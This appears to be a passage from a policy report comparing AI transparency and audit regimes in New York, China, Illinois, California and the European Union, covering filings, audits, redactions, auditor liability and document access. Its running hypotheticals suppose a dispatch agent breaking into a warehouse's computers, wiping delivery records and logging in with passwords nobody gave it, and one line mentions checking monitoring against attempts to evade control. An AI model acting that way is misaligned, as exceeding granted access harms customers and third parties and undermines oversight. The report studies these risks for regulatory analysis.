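Confidentiality is the main difficulty. Section 1422 keeps reports that DIGIT shares exempt from disclosure under New York's public records law, but New York can't control how another state answers a request. If DIGIT sends a summary to an agency in a state with no AI law and a newspaper there requests it, the agency has to apply its own state's records act, which may protect trade secrets but probably has no exemption for AI risk summaries. A secure platform would protect the document from hackers but not from a records request. States would need agreements on how to handle such documents, and some would need new laws to make those agreements binding, so "without new legislation" describes sending reports more accurately than keeping them secret afterwards.

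The exchange might also run only from New York to California at first, because California's act does not expressly authorise the sharing of internal-use summaries.

Developers reasonably worry that sharing a description of a model's weaknesses with more recipients makes a leak more likely. DIGIT could reduce this risk by keeping the full summary in New York and sharing only the facts another state needs, such as the type of evasion and whether it is continuing.

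### China's filing of generative AI services

China registers services before they reach the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (the national internet regulator) and six other bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. In practice, this covers most chatbots open to the public.

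China has two filings, which are easy to confuse. The algorithm filing comes from rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. The provider submits its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report, and a text it proposes to make public. If the material is complete, the regulator issues a number and publishes the entry. The public text is usually a short account of how the algorithm works and what it is for. The regulator does not publish the self-assessment.

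The generative AI service filing is more demanding. A provider applies to the internet regulator's provincial office, which forwards the application to the national office. The application includes the provider's security assessment and supporting documents such as its user agreement, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions.

China's national cybersecurity standards committee described the assessment in a technical document of February 2024, TC260-003, from which a national standard that took effect in November 2025 developed. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups. They range from content that violates "core socialist values" and discrimination to commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and inaccurate answers in fields such as medicine. The provider can do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it, and must show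 that it has met a series of numerical tests:

| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Result it must reach |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
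| Questions the model should not refuse | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

A model can therefore give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass that test. The last test discourages providers from making a model that refuses almost everything just to pass the others.

Chinese officials call this a filing rather than a licence, but a provider that can't complete it can't safely launch, so it works much like a licence. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials also tested companies' models by putting batches of questions to them, many on politically sensitive subjects. New York's registration involves no similar testing, and a developer can complete it without giving the state access to a model.

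In April 2024 the Cyberspace Administration began publishing a list of the services that had completed the filing. The list gives each service's model, company, locality and filing date, and later editions add the filing number. By the end of 2024 it included 302 services. The regulator also told providers to display, in a prominent place or on the product's details page, the name and filing number of the model they use.

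The display rule matters most to people who buy software built on someone else's model. An application that calls a filed model through a programming interface generally goes through a lighter registration with the provincial office, but it must still show its users which filed model it runs on. A customer in China can look up the number shown in the app in the published list, whereas a customer in New York has to ask the seller for this information.

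The public does not get the assessment, the test questions, the model's scores or the regulator's correspondence with the company. Article 19 of the measures requires officials and outside bodies involved in assessments and inspections to keep trade secrets, state secrets and personal information confidential. A customer who looks up two models can't tell whether one scored 91% on the test of its answers and the other 99%, or whether either had to apply more than once.

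### What a customer can conclude from each register

Suppose the freight company has a branch in New York and another in Shanghai, and each is choosing an AI product.

| What the branch wants to know | New York's list | China's list and display rule |
|---|---|---|
| Which company filed | Yes | Yes |
| Which model the filing covers | No | Yes |
| Which model a given app runs on | No | Yes, for apps under the display rule |
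| Whether officials tested the model first | Registration requires no test | Officials can test before accepting the filing |
| How the model performed | No | No |

The Shanghai branch learns more. If it finds the model on the list, it can conclude that the provider submitted a security assessment for it and that the regulator accepted the filing. But China's tests deal mainly with what a model writes, and a model could pass all of them and still break into a warehouse's computers when given control of dispatch software. The acceptance also has a date, and the 2024 document calls for a new assessment after an important update, but the branch can't see whether the provider did one or what it found.

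The New York branch can conclude only that the developer accepts that the heaviest duties apply to it. That is useful in a different way, because those duties concern catastrophic risk, including cyberattacks that a model carries out on its own, and the branch can use them to work out which public documents to look for. A listed developer must have a safety framework on its website and publish risk summaries with each new frontier model. If the branch can't find these documents, it can ask the developer about them and may have reason to report the matter to the Attorney General.

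Missing entries also need careful interpretation in China, because the measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A dispatch tool that a company builds for its own staff may need no filing. For a public chatbot, a missing filing number is a stronger warning, because the provider may be operating unlawfully and the service could shut down at short notice.

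## Illinois: an independent safety audit published with redactions

Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor to check every year whether they follow their own safety frameworks, and to publish the auditor's report with redactions. Customers can't learn this from New York's register or China's. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the Illinois law as the first in the United States to mandate such audits.

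Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, now Public Act 104-0538, on 7 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must also have a disclosure statement on file, as in New York. From 1 January 2028, they must publish a framework and hire an auditor. A company that later becomes a large frontier developer has 90 days to hire one. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

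### Who may be the auditor

The developer chooses and pays its auditor, as companies do for financial audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make any payment depend on the results.

An auditor may still have reasons to be lenient. The act sets no minimum term, so a developer can replace its auditor after one critical report. The act also does not expressly ban auditors from reviewing their own work. If a consulting firm helped to write the developer's framework last year and has since been paid in full, it might no longer have a "financial interest" in the developer. The report must list conflicts of interest among the people who worked on the audit, so readers may see the connection if the same people did both jobs.

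The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with frontier model safety experts, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. The act does not create a licence for AI auditors or require the state to approve a developer's choice of auditor. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates at first, because financial auditors may lack technical expertise, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence.

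### What the auditor sees and reports

The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for its work, including the unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. To protect its secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, the developer may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, sign a confidentiality agreement, and accept limits on taking notes or keeping copies.

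If the developer's test records describe in detail how its model broke into a practice network, the developer has a good reason to keep copies from leaving the building. But an auditor who could take no notes would struggle to write a detailed report, and would find it even harder to defend the report a year later. The act does not provide for an auditor who thinks the restrictions prevented a proper check, though the auditor could explain the problem when describing its methods.

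The report must have seven parts:

| Required part | What a reader may learn from it |
|---|---|
| Whether the developer substantially complied | The overall finding |
| Any material deviations, with reasons and recommendations | Which duties the developer missed, and why |
| A detailed assessment of internal controls | Whether the senior staff responsible have real authority |
| The people who took part in the audit | Whether AI specialists were among them |
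| Procedures for managing conflicts, and any conflicts | Whether those people had ties to the developer |
| The methods and the kind of information reviewed | How closely the auditor looked |
| The lead auditor's signature | Who certifies the results |

The audit tests compliance with Section 10 of the act, which among other things requires developers to send the state confidential summaries of risk from internal use. An auditor should check whether the developer sent them on schedule. If it sent only three of the four due in a year, the auditor would probably report the missing one as a material deviation, and the developer would struggle to justify redacting that finding as a trade secret. The software firm in the freight example could learn from the published report that its developer had missed a filing. Neither California nor New York requires anyone to disclose a missed filing.

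Section 10 also contains the redaction rule, which follows California's. The auditor can compare the published framework with the unredacted version and judge whether each redaction was necessary. Redactions in the audit report are harder to check because the developer makes them after the auditor has finished, though the next year's auditor could review them.

The act limits the audit to compliance with Section 10, although the law firms Latham & Watkins and Cooley describe it as covering the whole act. The duties to report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor may still look at how the developer handles incidents, because the framework must cover this and the developer must follow its framework. But customers cannot treat a clean report as a finding that the developer told the state about every incident.

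### Who receives the full report

Once the auditor delivers its report, the developer has 30 days to post a redacted copy on its website, along with a short summary of the auditor's findings. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The developer keeps an unredacted copy while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward.

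The act gives state officials no right to see the whole audit report. If they ask for access, the developer must provide the report "with redactions", subject to the same redaction rule. Cooley's guide describes the state as receiving "the audit report" and doesn't mention redactions there, so its readers could easily assume that officials see the whole document.

Yet the act also exempts "any unredacted version" of the report held by the agency or the Attorney General from public records requests. It is unclear why either would have one. The Attorney General might obtain a full copy in a lawsuit, or a developer might volunteer it. A neighbouring exemption covers auditors' working papers "to the extent" that they come into the state's possession, which suggests that legislators were planning for documents the state would not routinely receive. The exemption for unredacted versions could also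 be left over from a draft that gave the state the full report. The act appears to contain at least one drafting error, since it exempts employees' reports "made under Section 30" although the whistleblower rules are in Section 20.

The act also leaves unclear whether officials must accept the same redactions as the public. A developer may redact only what is "necessary" to protect an interest such as its trade secrets. Officials could argue that protecting a secret requires hiding it from competitors but not from a public authority, so they should receive a fuller copy when they ask for access. They could add that the access clause would otherwise give them little beyond the copy they already have. The developer could reply that the redaction rule does not distinguish between readers.

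If officials won that argument, the records exemption might not protect the copy they received. A report with half its redactions removed is still not "unredacted", so a newspaper could request it, and the agency might have to rely on a general exemption, such as the one for trade secrets. For now, customers should assume that nobody in state government has read the auditor's complete findings.

### What a clean audit does not establish

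The auditor decides only whether the developer substantially complied with Section 10, which includes following the framework the developer wrote for itself. A clean audit therefore does not mean that the developer's models are safe, though a reader may take it that way.

Suppose two developers each give a new model 20 hacking tasks before release. The first developer's framework requires extra safeguards if the model completes more than 5 tasks, and the second's if it completes more than 15. The first model completes 4 and the second completes 12, so both developers release their models without extra safeguards. Both can receive clean audits, although the second model completed three times as many tasks. A customer could discover this only by reading the audit reports alongside the frameworks, and only if the developers had published their thresholds.

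Cooley lists greater confidence in "model safety and security" as a benefit of external verification. Some extra confidence is reasonable, because a developer that skips its own tests is more likely to release a dangerous model by mistake. But the audit is better evidence that the developer followed its procedure than that the procedure was adequate.

It isn't clear how thoroughly the auditor must examine the developer's technical claims. Section 10 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor may need to check, for example, a system card's claim that monitoring catches nearly all attempts to evade control. The auditor could rerun the test, inspect a sample of its records, or ask the staff who ran it. The act doesn't specify which, so customers should read the description of the auditor's methods as closely as the finding.

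The assessment of internal controls could be more revealing, because the auditor has to do more than decide whether the developer complied. Latham & Watkins expects auditors to examine whether the people responsible for safety have enough authority and resources. A customer might learn, for example, that the head of safety can advise against a release but can't stop it.

The report covers the developer as a whole and doesn't have to name the models that the auditor examined, so the software firm may not know whether the model it rents was among them. The act also uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes a break-in that costs a warehouse $3 million.

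### When an outsider can sue the auditor

Suppose the auditor wrongly reports that the developer ran every test its framework requires. The freight company reads the report, buys the dispatch software, and loses $2 million when the agent wipes its delivery records. The Illinois act gives the company no right to sue and penalizes only developers, so the auditor faces no fine under the act. But the act preserves remedies under existing law, so the company could try to sue the auditor for negligence. Its chances would depend on which state's law applied.

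In *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche*, Cardozo (1931) wrote for New York's highest court that accountants who made an honest mistake were not liable for negligence to a lender with whom they had no contract. EBSCO's *Ultramares Case Establishes Liability for Auditors* quotes his concern that a single slip could expose them to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He had earlier let a buyer of beans recover from a weigher hired by the seller, but that weigher knew who would rely on the weight.

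Under the Ultramares rule, the freight company would probably lose because it has no contract with the auditor. It could still sue for fraud, and would have a much stronger case if the auditor certified that it had checked the test records when it had never opened them.

Many states follow a broader rule from section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of case law by the American Law Institute. Under this rule, a person who carelessly supplies false information in the course of business can be liable, but only to people whom the supplier means to guide, or knows that its client means to guide, in a particular transaction or a similar one. The auditor need not know their names. If the developer told the auditor that it would show the report to five software firms negotiating contracts, those firms could probably sue. The freight company would have a weaker claim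 because it found the report on a website that anyone can read.

The same section is broader for people with a public duty to provide information, who can be liable to anyone in the class the duty is meant to protect. The freight company could argue that the Illinois act creates such a duty. The auditor would answer that the act is meant to protect the public from catastrophes and does not cover lost delivery records.

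A separate Illinois statute, section 30.1 of the Public Accounting Act, bars damages claims against accountants by people who have no contract with them, with two exceptions. Accountants remain liable for fraud or intentional misrepresentation. They can also be liable if they knew that "a primary intent of the client" was for their work to benefit or influence the particular person who is suing. The Christian Science Monitor's *Illinois pulls accountants out of the line of fire from third-party lawsuits* reported in 1986 that judges had been allowing more claims by outsiders since about 1960, and that Illinois had reversed the trend.

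The client here is the developer. Even if the freight company always meant to rely on the report, its intent is irrelevant under the statute, according to an article on Mondaq. The developer hired the auditor mainly because the law required it, and probably never thought about this freight company. The statute lets an accountant name in writing the people who are intended to rely on its work and send them a copy, so the software firm could improve its position by asking to be named before it signs its contract.

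Outsiders have a better argument when the accountant's work concerns them directly. In *Freeman, Freeman and Salzman, P.C. v. Lipper*, investors sued PricewaterhouseCoopers, which had audited the accounts of funds in which they were partners. The trial court dismissed their claims. On appeal, two judges wrote that the investors did not have to plead the client's primary intent, because that was a defence for the accountant to raise. The investors had relied on both the audited accounts and schedules showing the value of their own stakes. A published AI audit contains nothing that specific to each reader.

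The statute protects only those "licensed or authorized to practice under this Act", and the AI law does not require auditors to be accountants. An accounting firm could probably claim this protection for a safety audit, because the statute covers "professional services" in general terms, but a laboratory of AI researchers could not. An outside AI specialist hired by the accounting firm might face a claim that the firm itself could defeat, because the statute also protects a firm's employees, partners, members, officers and shareholders but does not mention its contractors.

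The laboratory would not automatically be liable to everyone who read its report. Illinois courts would have to choose a rule for it, and might borrow the one they use for lawyers. Hinshaw's *Attorney Owed No Duty to Plaintiffs as Intended Third-Party Beneficiaries* describes a 1982 Illinois Supreme Court decision that requires a non-client to prove that the main purpose of the lawyer-client relationship was to benefit or influence the non-client. The freight company would probably fail that test too.

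### Objections to a mandatory audit

SB 315 passed the Illinois House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, but according to Akerman several technology trade groups opposed it. The Computer and Communications Industry Association argued that Illinois did not yet have the standards or qualified evaluators the audits would need. It urged the state to follow Virginia and Connecticut, which had told agencies to study whether independent verification was feasible before requiring it. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, warned that companies would have to expose sensitive systems to "untested auditors".

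Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the House, replied that a robust market for audits was developing that included large international accounting firms. OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have to pay for audits, supported the bill. Anthropic's head of state and local government relations said the bill would help set a baseline for every leading developer. The companies' support suggests that the burden is manageable for the largest developers, though both also benefit if competitors have to bear it.

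The trade groups are right that auditors will lack an agreed standard for some of this work, particularly for assessing internal controls. But auditors don't need a national standard to check simple duties, such as whether a developer published its framework or sent its risk summaries. The security restrictions partly address the concern about sensitive systems, though they also limit the audit somewhat.

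Developers also worry that a candid audit report could be used against them. Cooley warned that regulators could use audit reports as "roadmaps" to a company's weaknesses and that the findings could become evidence in lawsuits. It advised companies to review the role of legal privilege in the process. The possible use of the findings as evidence would give an insurer, or a warehouse operator that had suffered a loss, a reason to want the audit.

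### California's registry of auditors and voluntary verifiers

California has begun to address the shortage of standards without requiring any developer to commission an audit. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1405, which regulates AI auditors, and Senate Bill 813, which creates a voluntary system of "independent verification organizations". Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that she expected 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit" and that other states might follow.

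The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires California's Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", meaning an audit of internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law, without registering. Auditors must list the laws they audit under, their accreditations and their standard procedures, from which they may redact trade secrets. The registry must carry a notice that registration is not a state endorsement.

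AB 1405 has stricter independence rules than the Illinois act. An auditor may not evaluate its own work or assign anyone who, as an employee of the client in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to fix or contest the problem. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them.

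California's AB 1405 requires an auditor to give the client a report that includes the audit's limitations, such as matters it did not assess and evidence it could not obtain. Illinois does not require such a list. But California's auditors report only to the client, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish the report. The software firm might therefore find an auditor's name and procedures in the registry but still have to ask the developer for the report.

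Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft of AB 1405 as "premature", according to Citizen Portal, a website that covers public meetings. She argued that a registry without clear standards would lead to audits of uneven quality and create distrust. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition replied that businesses could not work without audited financial statements. Financial auditors, however, work with established accounting rules, while an AI auditor may have to use a framework that its client wrote. The enacted version requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which suggests that legislators accepted part of Bennett's point.

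It is uncertain whether AB 1405 will apply to Illinois audits. Its phrase "state law" presumably means California law, but the controls that an Illinois auditor checks are largely ones that California already requires. However, AB 1405 does not affect audits under another statute that becomes operative before AB 1405's own "effective dates". Illinois's audit duty begins a year before California's registration duty, so an auditor could argue that it need not register. Registration matters partly because registered auditors must keep the evidence for their results for ten years, which may be difficult if a developer prevents them from making copies.

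SB 813 comes closer to addressing whether a model is safe. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating auditors. The criteria cover auditors' proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, their independence and how they manage conflicts of interest. Designated auditors must report each year to the agency and the Legislature on their methods, but developers don't have to hire one. Illinois auditors could use the criteria, which are due by the day Illinois's audit duty begins.

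SB 813 also affects lawsuits over harm caused by AI. An audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Suppose the warehouse sues the developer in California after the break-in, and the developer produces a favourable audit. The court can treat it as evidence that the developer took care, but the warehouse could still win, for example by showing that the developer changed the model after the audit. The warehouse could not win solely by showing that the developer had failed to meet one of the standards.

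## European Union: different documents for the regulator, for system builders and for the public

Under the European Union's AI Act, the regulator can demand most of what a model's developer has recorded about building and testing it. Companies that build software on the model have a right to a shorter set of documents, and the public can read a summary of the training data. The American state laws give software builders, including the software firm in the freight example, no such right.

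The duties fall on the developers, or "providers", of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes a model has if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws, so the act covers some models that they leave out. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these developers through its AI Office.

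### The two sets of documentation

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires a developer to keep up-to-date technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, including the results. The developer has to provide this documentation only when the AI Office or a national authority requests it. Developers send California their risk summaries on a schedule, but in the EU, years can pass without any official reading a developer's technical documentation.

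The second set is for companies that build, or intend to build, AI systems on the model, so the software firm can ask for it before signing a contract. The documents must give the firm a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and enough information to meet its own duties under the act.

The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* reproduces the minimum contents of the documents for the regulator, and the European Commission's *Annex XII* does the same for the documents for system builders. The last three rows of the table apply only to models with systemic risk.

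| Information | Annex XI, for the AI Office | Annex XII, for system builders |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, use policy, release date, distribution and licence | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Format of inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes, with their maximum size |
| Tools and instructions needed for integration | Yes | Yes |
| How the model interacts with outside hardware and software | Not listed | Yes |
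| Training data | Type, origin and preparation, with amounts and checks for bias | Type, origin and preparation |
| Design choices and training methods | Yes | No |
| Computing power, training time and energy use | Yes | No |
| Detailed account of evaluations and their results | Yes | No |
| Adversarial testing and changes made to the model | Yes, where applicable | No |
| How the system's software components fit together | Yes, where applicable | No |

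The row on adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, matters most to the software firm. Suppose the developer's testers gave the model 40 chances to break into a practice network and it succeeded 9 times. The AI Office could read about this result in the technical file, but Annex XII does not require the developer to share it with the firm.

The firm can still argue for disclosure, because the annex lists only a minimum. Article 53 separately requires documents that explain the model's capabilities and limitations, and a firm building an agent with access to other companies' computers can hardly understand those limitations without knowing that the model breaks into networks. The developer could reply that the same article protects its trade secrets. Disclosing the success rate and withholding the methods would be a reasonable compromise, but the act does not specify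 this.

Some system builders may get less documentation, or get it later. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights, architecture and usage information public, does not have to prepare either set of documents unless the model poses systemic risk. Developers of models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a firm renting access to an older model may have to wait for its documents.

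### What the public can read

Every developer covered by the act, including developers of open-source models, must publish a summary of the content it used for training. *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), describes the Commission's template for this summary as a way to give an overview of the data and list the main collections. Under the template, larger developers are to list the top 10% of the internet domains they took content from, ranked by the amount taken.

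The summary is mainly useful to copyright holders. A newspaper can check whether its website is listed and decide whether to complain. The freight company would learn nothing from the summary about whether its dispatch agent might attack a warehouse's computers.

The public is also entitled to a list of models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish the list and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Unlike New York's register of developers, the list must identify models, so a customer who knows which model its software uses can check whether that model is listed.

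If the model is listed, the customer knows that the developer must evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. A listing suggests that the model is powerful enough to cause large-scale harm, and it is not an approval. A missing entry is harder to interpret, because Article 52 sets no deadline for the first edition of the list, a new model may not have been added yet, and a developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months.

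### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Signing is voluntary. Under Article 53, a developer can use an approved code to demonstrate compliance until European technical standards are available. A developer that follows neither must show the Commission that its own method is adequate. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

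The transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form that combines the two annexes. Each entry shows whether it is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. The software firm can therefore see from a blank copy which facts the model's developer must record but may withhold from it. Signatories must keep old versions of the form until ten years after the model goes on the market. The code encourages them to consider publishing parts of the completed form but does not require it.

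A downstream provider can also request information beyond what the form provides. The signatory must supply it if the provider needs it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations for its own product, or to comply with the act. The signatory must answer within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances.

Suppose the software firm asks on 3 March whether the model, when given a web browser, has ever tried to log in with passwords nobody gave it. The developer should answer by 17 March. It would find this question harder to refuse than a request for "all safety testing", because the firm can explain exactly why it needs the answer for a dispatch agent with a browser. The developer may still insist on confidentiality, in which case the firm might not be free to share the answer with the freight company.

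Under the safety chapter, the developer sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report, a name OpenAI's framework also uses. The report describes the model, the developer's assessment of its systemic risks, the safeguards and the reasons for releasing it. It also includes any available reports from outside evaluators. The AI Office receives the Model Report without having to ask, and with no redactions except those required by national security law.

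The report is normally due by the time the developer puts the model on the EU market. A developer acting in good faith may send the full version up to 15 business days later if it immediately sends an interim report with its reasons for going ahead. Customers could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the AI Office has the complete report. The code also doesn't require the AI Office's approval before release.

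The public may get a summary, but only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms. The developer may leave out details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The developer need not publish a summary for a model that is at least as safe as one it has already assessed fully.

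A customer can therefore infer little from a missing summary. The developer may have judged its model no riskier than the last one, decided that publication would not help with systemic risk, or failed to do what it promised. A European customer may learn more from a Californian transparency report, in which developers must mark and explain redactions. The code does not require this for its summaries.

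### Article 78 and requests for documents

Article 78 of the act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code. It also protects inspections and investigations. Authorities may request only data they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it. As in California, these rules restrict the people who receive a developer's documents and do not stop the developer from showing its own copies to a customer.

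Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that Article 78 appears to balance commercial secrecy against regulators' needs but creates an imbalance in practice, and called for regulators to have confidential but enforceable access. The post attributes the words "must not prevent or hinder effective enforcement" to Article 78, but the enacted article does not contain them. The concern is reasonable, since developers can use secrecy to slow an investigation. But it applies less to general-purpose models, because other articles let the Commission demand documents and fine developers that refuse.

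The final paragraph of *Article 78* lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. New York's regulator could perhaps receive a Model Report under such an agreement. The European rule addresses the problem with sharing between American states by requiring the recipient to promise confidentiality before it receives the document.

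A separate EU law on access to documents, Regulation 1049/2001, lets EU citizens, residents and companies registered in the EU request documents that the Commission holds, so Article 78 does not by itself settle whether they can obtain one. This right covers an insurer in Munich but not one in Chicago. The Commission ordinarily has 15 working days to answer and can extend this by another 15.

If the Munich insurer requests the Model Report for the model behind the dispatch software, the Commission would normally consult the developer first. It must refuse access to any part whose release would undermine public security, even if there is a strong public interest in releasing it. It must also refuse access to any part whose release would undermine commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies release. It must release any remaining parts.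 After a refusal, the insurer can ask the Commission to reconsider, and then go to the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman.

The courts have let the Commission presume that releasing documents from merger and cartel files, among others, would cause harm, so it can refuse access without examining each document. It would probably ask for a similar presumption for the AI Office's files, at least during an investigation.

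The insurer could point to *PTC Therapeutics International v European Medicines Agency*, a 2020 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. A drug company had tried to stop the agency from releasing a partly redacted clinical study report to someone who had requested it. The court rejected the company's argument that the agency had to presume the entire report confidential, and said the company needed to explain how releasing particular passages would harm it.

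Like a clinical study, a Model Report contains a company's test results for a product on sale. It may also contain instructions that would help an attacker, which is a stronger reason for secrecy than most drug companies have, so the insurer might get a heavily redacted copy. The insurer could learn something even from a refusal, because the Commission would usually have to acknowledge that it held the document.

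### Who has no right to the documentation

The act's definitions are in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the law that marks the amendments of July 2026. The software firm is a downstream provider because it built the dispatch agent on the developer's model and sells it under its own name. The freight company is a "deployer" because it uses the agent in its business. The insurer that covers the freight company has no role under the act.

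Neither of them can demand the Annex XII documents from the developer or use the code's 14-day procedure. The freight company can ask the software firm for copies, but the firm has no general duty to pass them on, and its contract with the developer may forbid sharing them. For "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the act separately requires instructions for business users. Ordinary dispatch software would probably not count as high-risk.

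A company is also a provider if it develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name for its own use. If the freight company's engineers built their own dispatch agent by connecting the same model to its delivery database, the company would be a downstream provider and could then ask the developer for the documents.

An insurer could qualify in the same way by building the model into a tool that reads claims. It would then have a right to documents for integrating the model, but the developer could require confidentiality and limit how the insurer used them. An underwriter who used the documents to price the freight company's policy might breach those terms.

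### A software builder's right to complain

If the developer withholds the required documents, the software firm can complain to the Commission. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 89 Monitoring Actions* states that the complaint must give the developer's point of contact, the relevant facts, and which provisions the firm thinks the developer broke and why. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) also asks the firm to explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider, and encourages it to attach evidence.

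The firm's best evidence may be its correspondence with the developer. If it asked for the Annex XII documents in January, received a link to a marketing page and got no answer when it wrote again in February, the Commission can assess the complaint without technical analysis. A complaint that the developer underestimated the model's ability to hack would be much harder to support, because the test results are in a file the firm can't read.

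The firm has to identify itself in a complaint, which could strain relations with the developer it depends on. The Commission promises to handle complaints confidentially, but the developer could often guess who had sent one. Individuals with a professional connection to a developer or a business user can report anonymously through a whistleblower tool.

A system builder that files a complaint doesn't gain access to the Commission's evidence. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), if proceedings began with a builder's complaint and the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must let the builder give its views before deciding to close the proceedings. But only the developer under investigation can ask to see the file, once it has received the preliminary findings. In most cases, the developer's outside lawyers and experts may then read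 the unredacted documents under strict terms.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the regulation allows the Commission to require a company in these proceedings to justify each claim of secrecy, supply a readable version without the secrets and briefly describe every deletion. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the information as non-confidential. The Commission can release even a genuine secret if an overriding interest favours disclosure, after giving the company a chance to object. California has no comparable procedure for testing a redaction before publication.

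### The Commission's powers and first requests

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order changes and restrict a model's sale in the EU. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, regardless of the developer's size.

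When the Commission tests a model, the implementing regulation allows it to request access to the source code, the weights and the computers that run the model. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging, so the developer can't see which tests the officials ran. Outside experts can do the testing, and the Commission must consider any contracts they had with a developer in the previous 12 months when it judges their independence. These powers let the Commission do much more than read a developer's own account, but the regulation doesn't require the Commission to test every model or to give customers the results.

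The AI Office sent its first requests for information within weeks. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, dated them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gave the date as 29 August and described two groups of requests. One concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

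Mätzler reported that the documents were titled "Simple request for information", but answering them is probably not optional. Mondaq described requests to model developers as legally binding, with fines for ignoring them as well as for false or incomplete answers. The title is a little confusing because, for AI systems, companies have no duty to answer a "simple" request, according to Mondaq, though a misleading answer can bring a fine.

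Outsiders learned about the requests because officials chose to talk about them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission had used its new powers, but she did not name the companies it had contacted. According to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), the Commission confirmed the number of companies on 1 September but still did not name them.

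A customer whose developer has published a detailed training summary can infer that the developer was probably not among the 30 that received copyright requests from the Commission. If the developer has published nothing, it may have received a request, or it may have avoided one by joining the informal talks.

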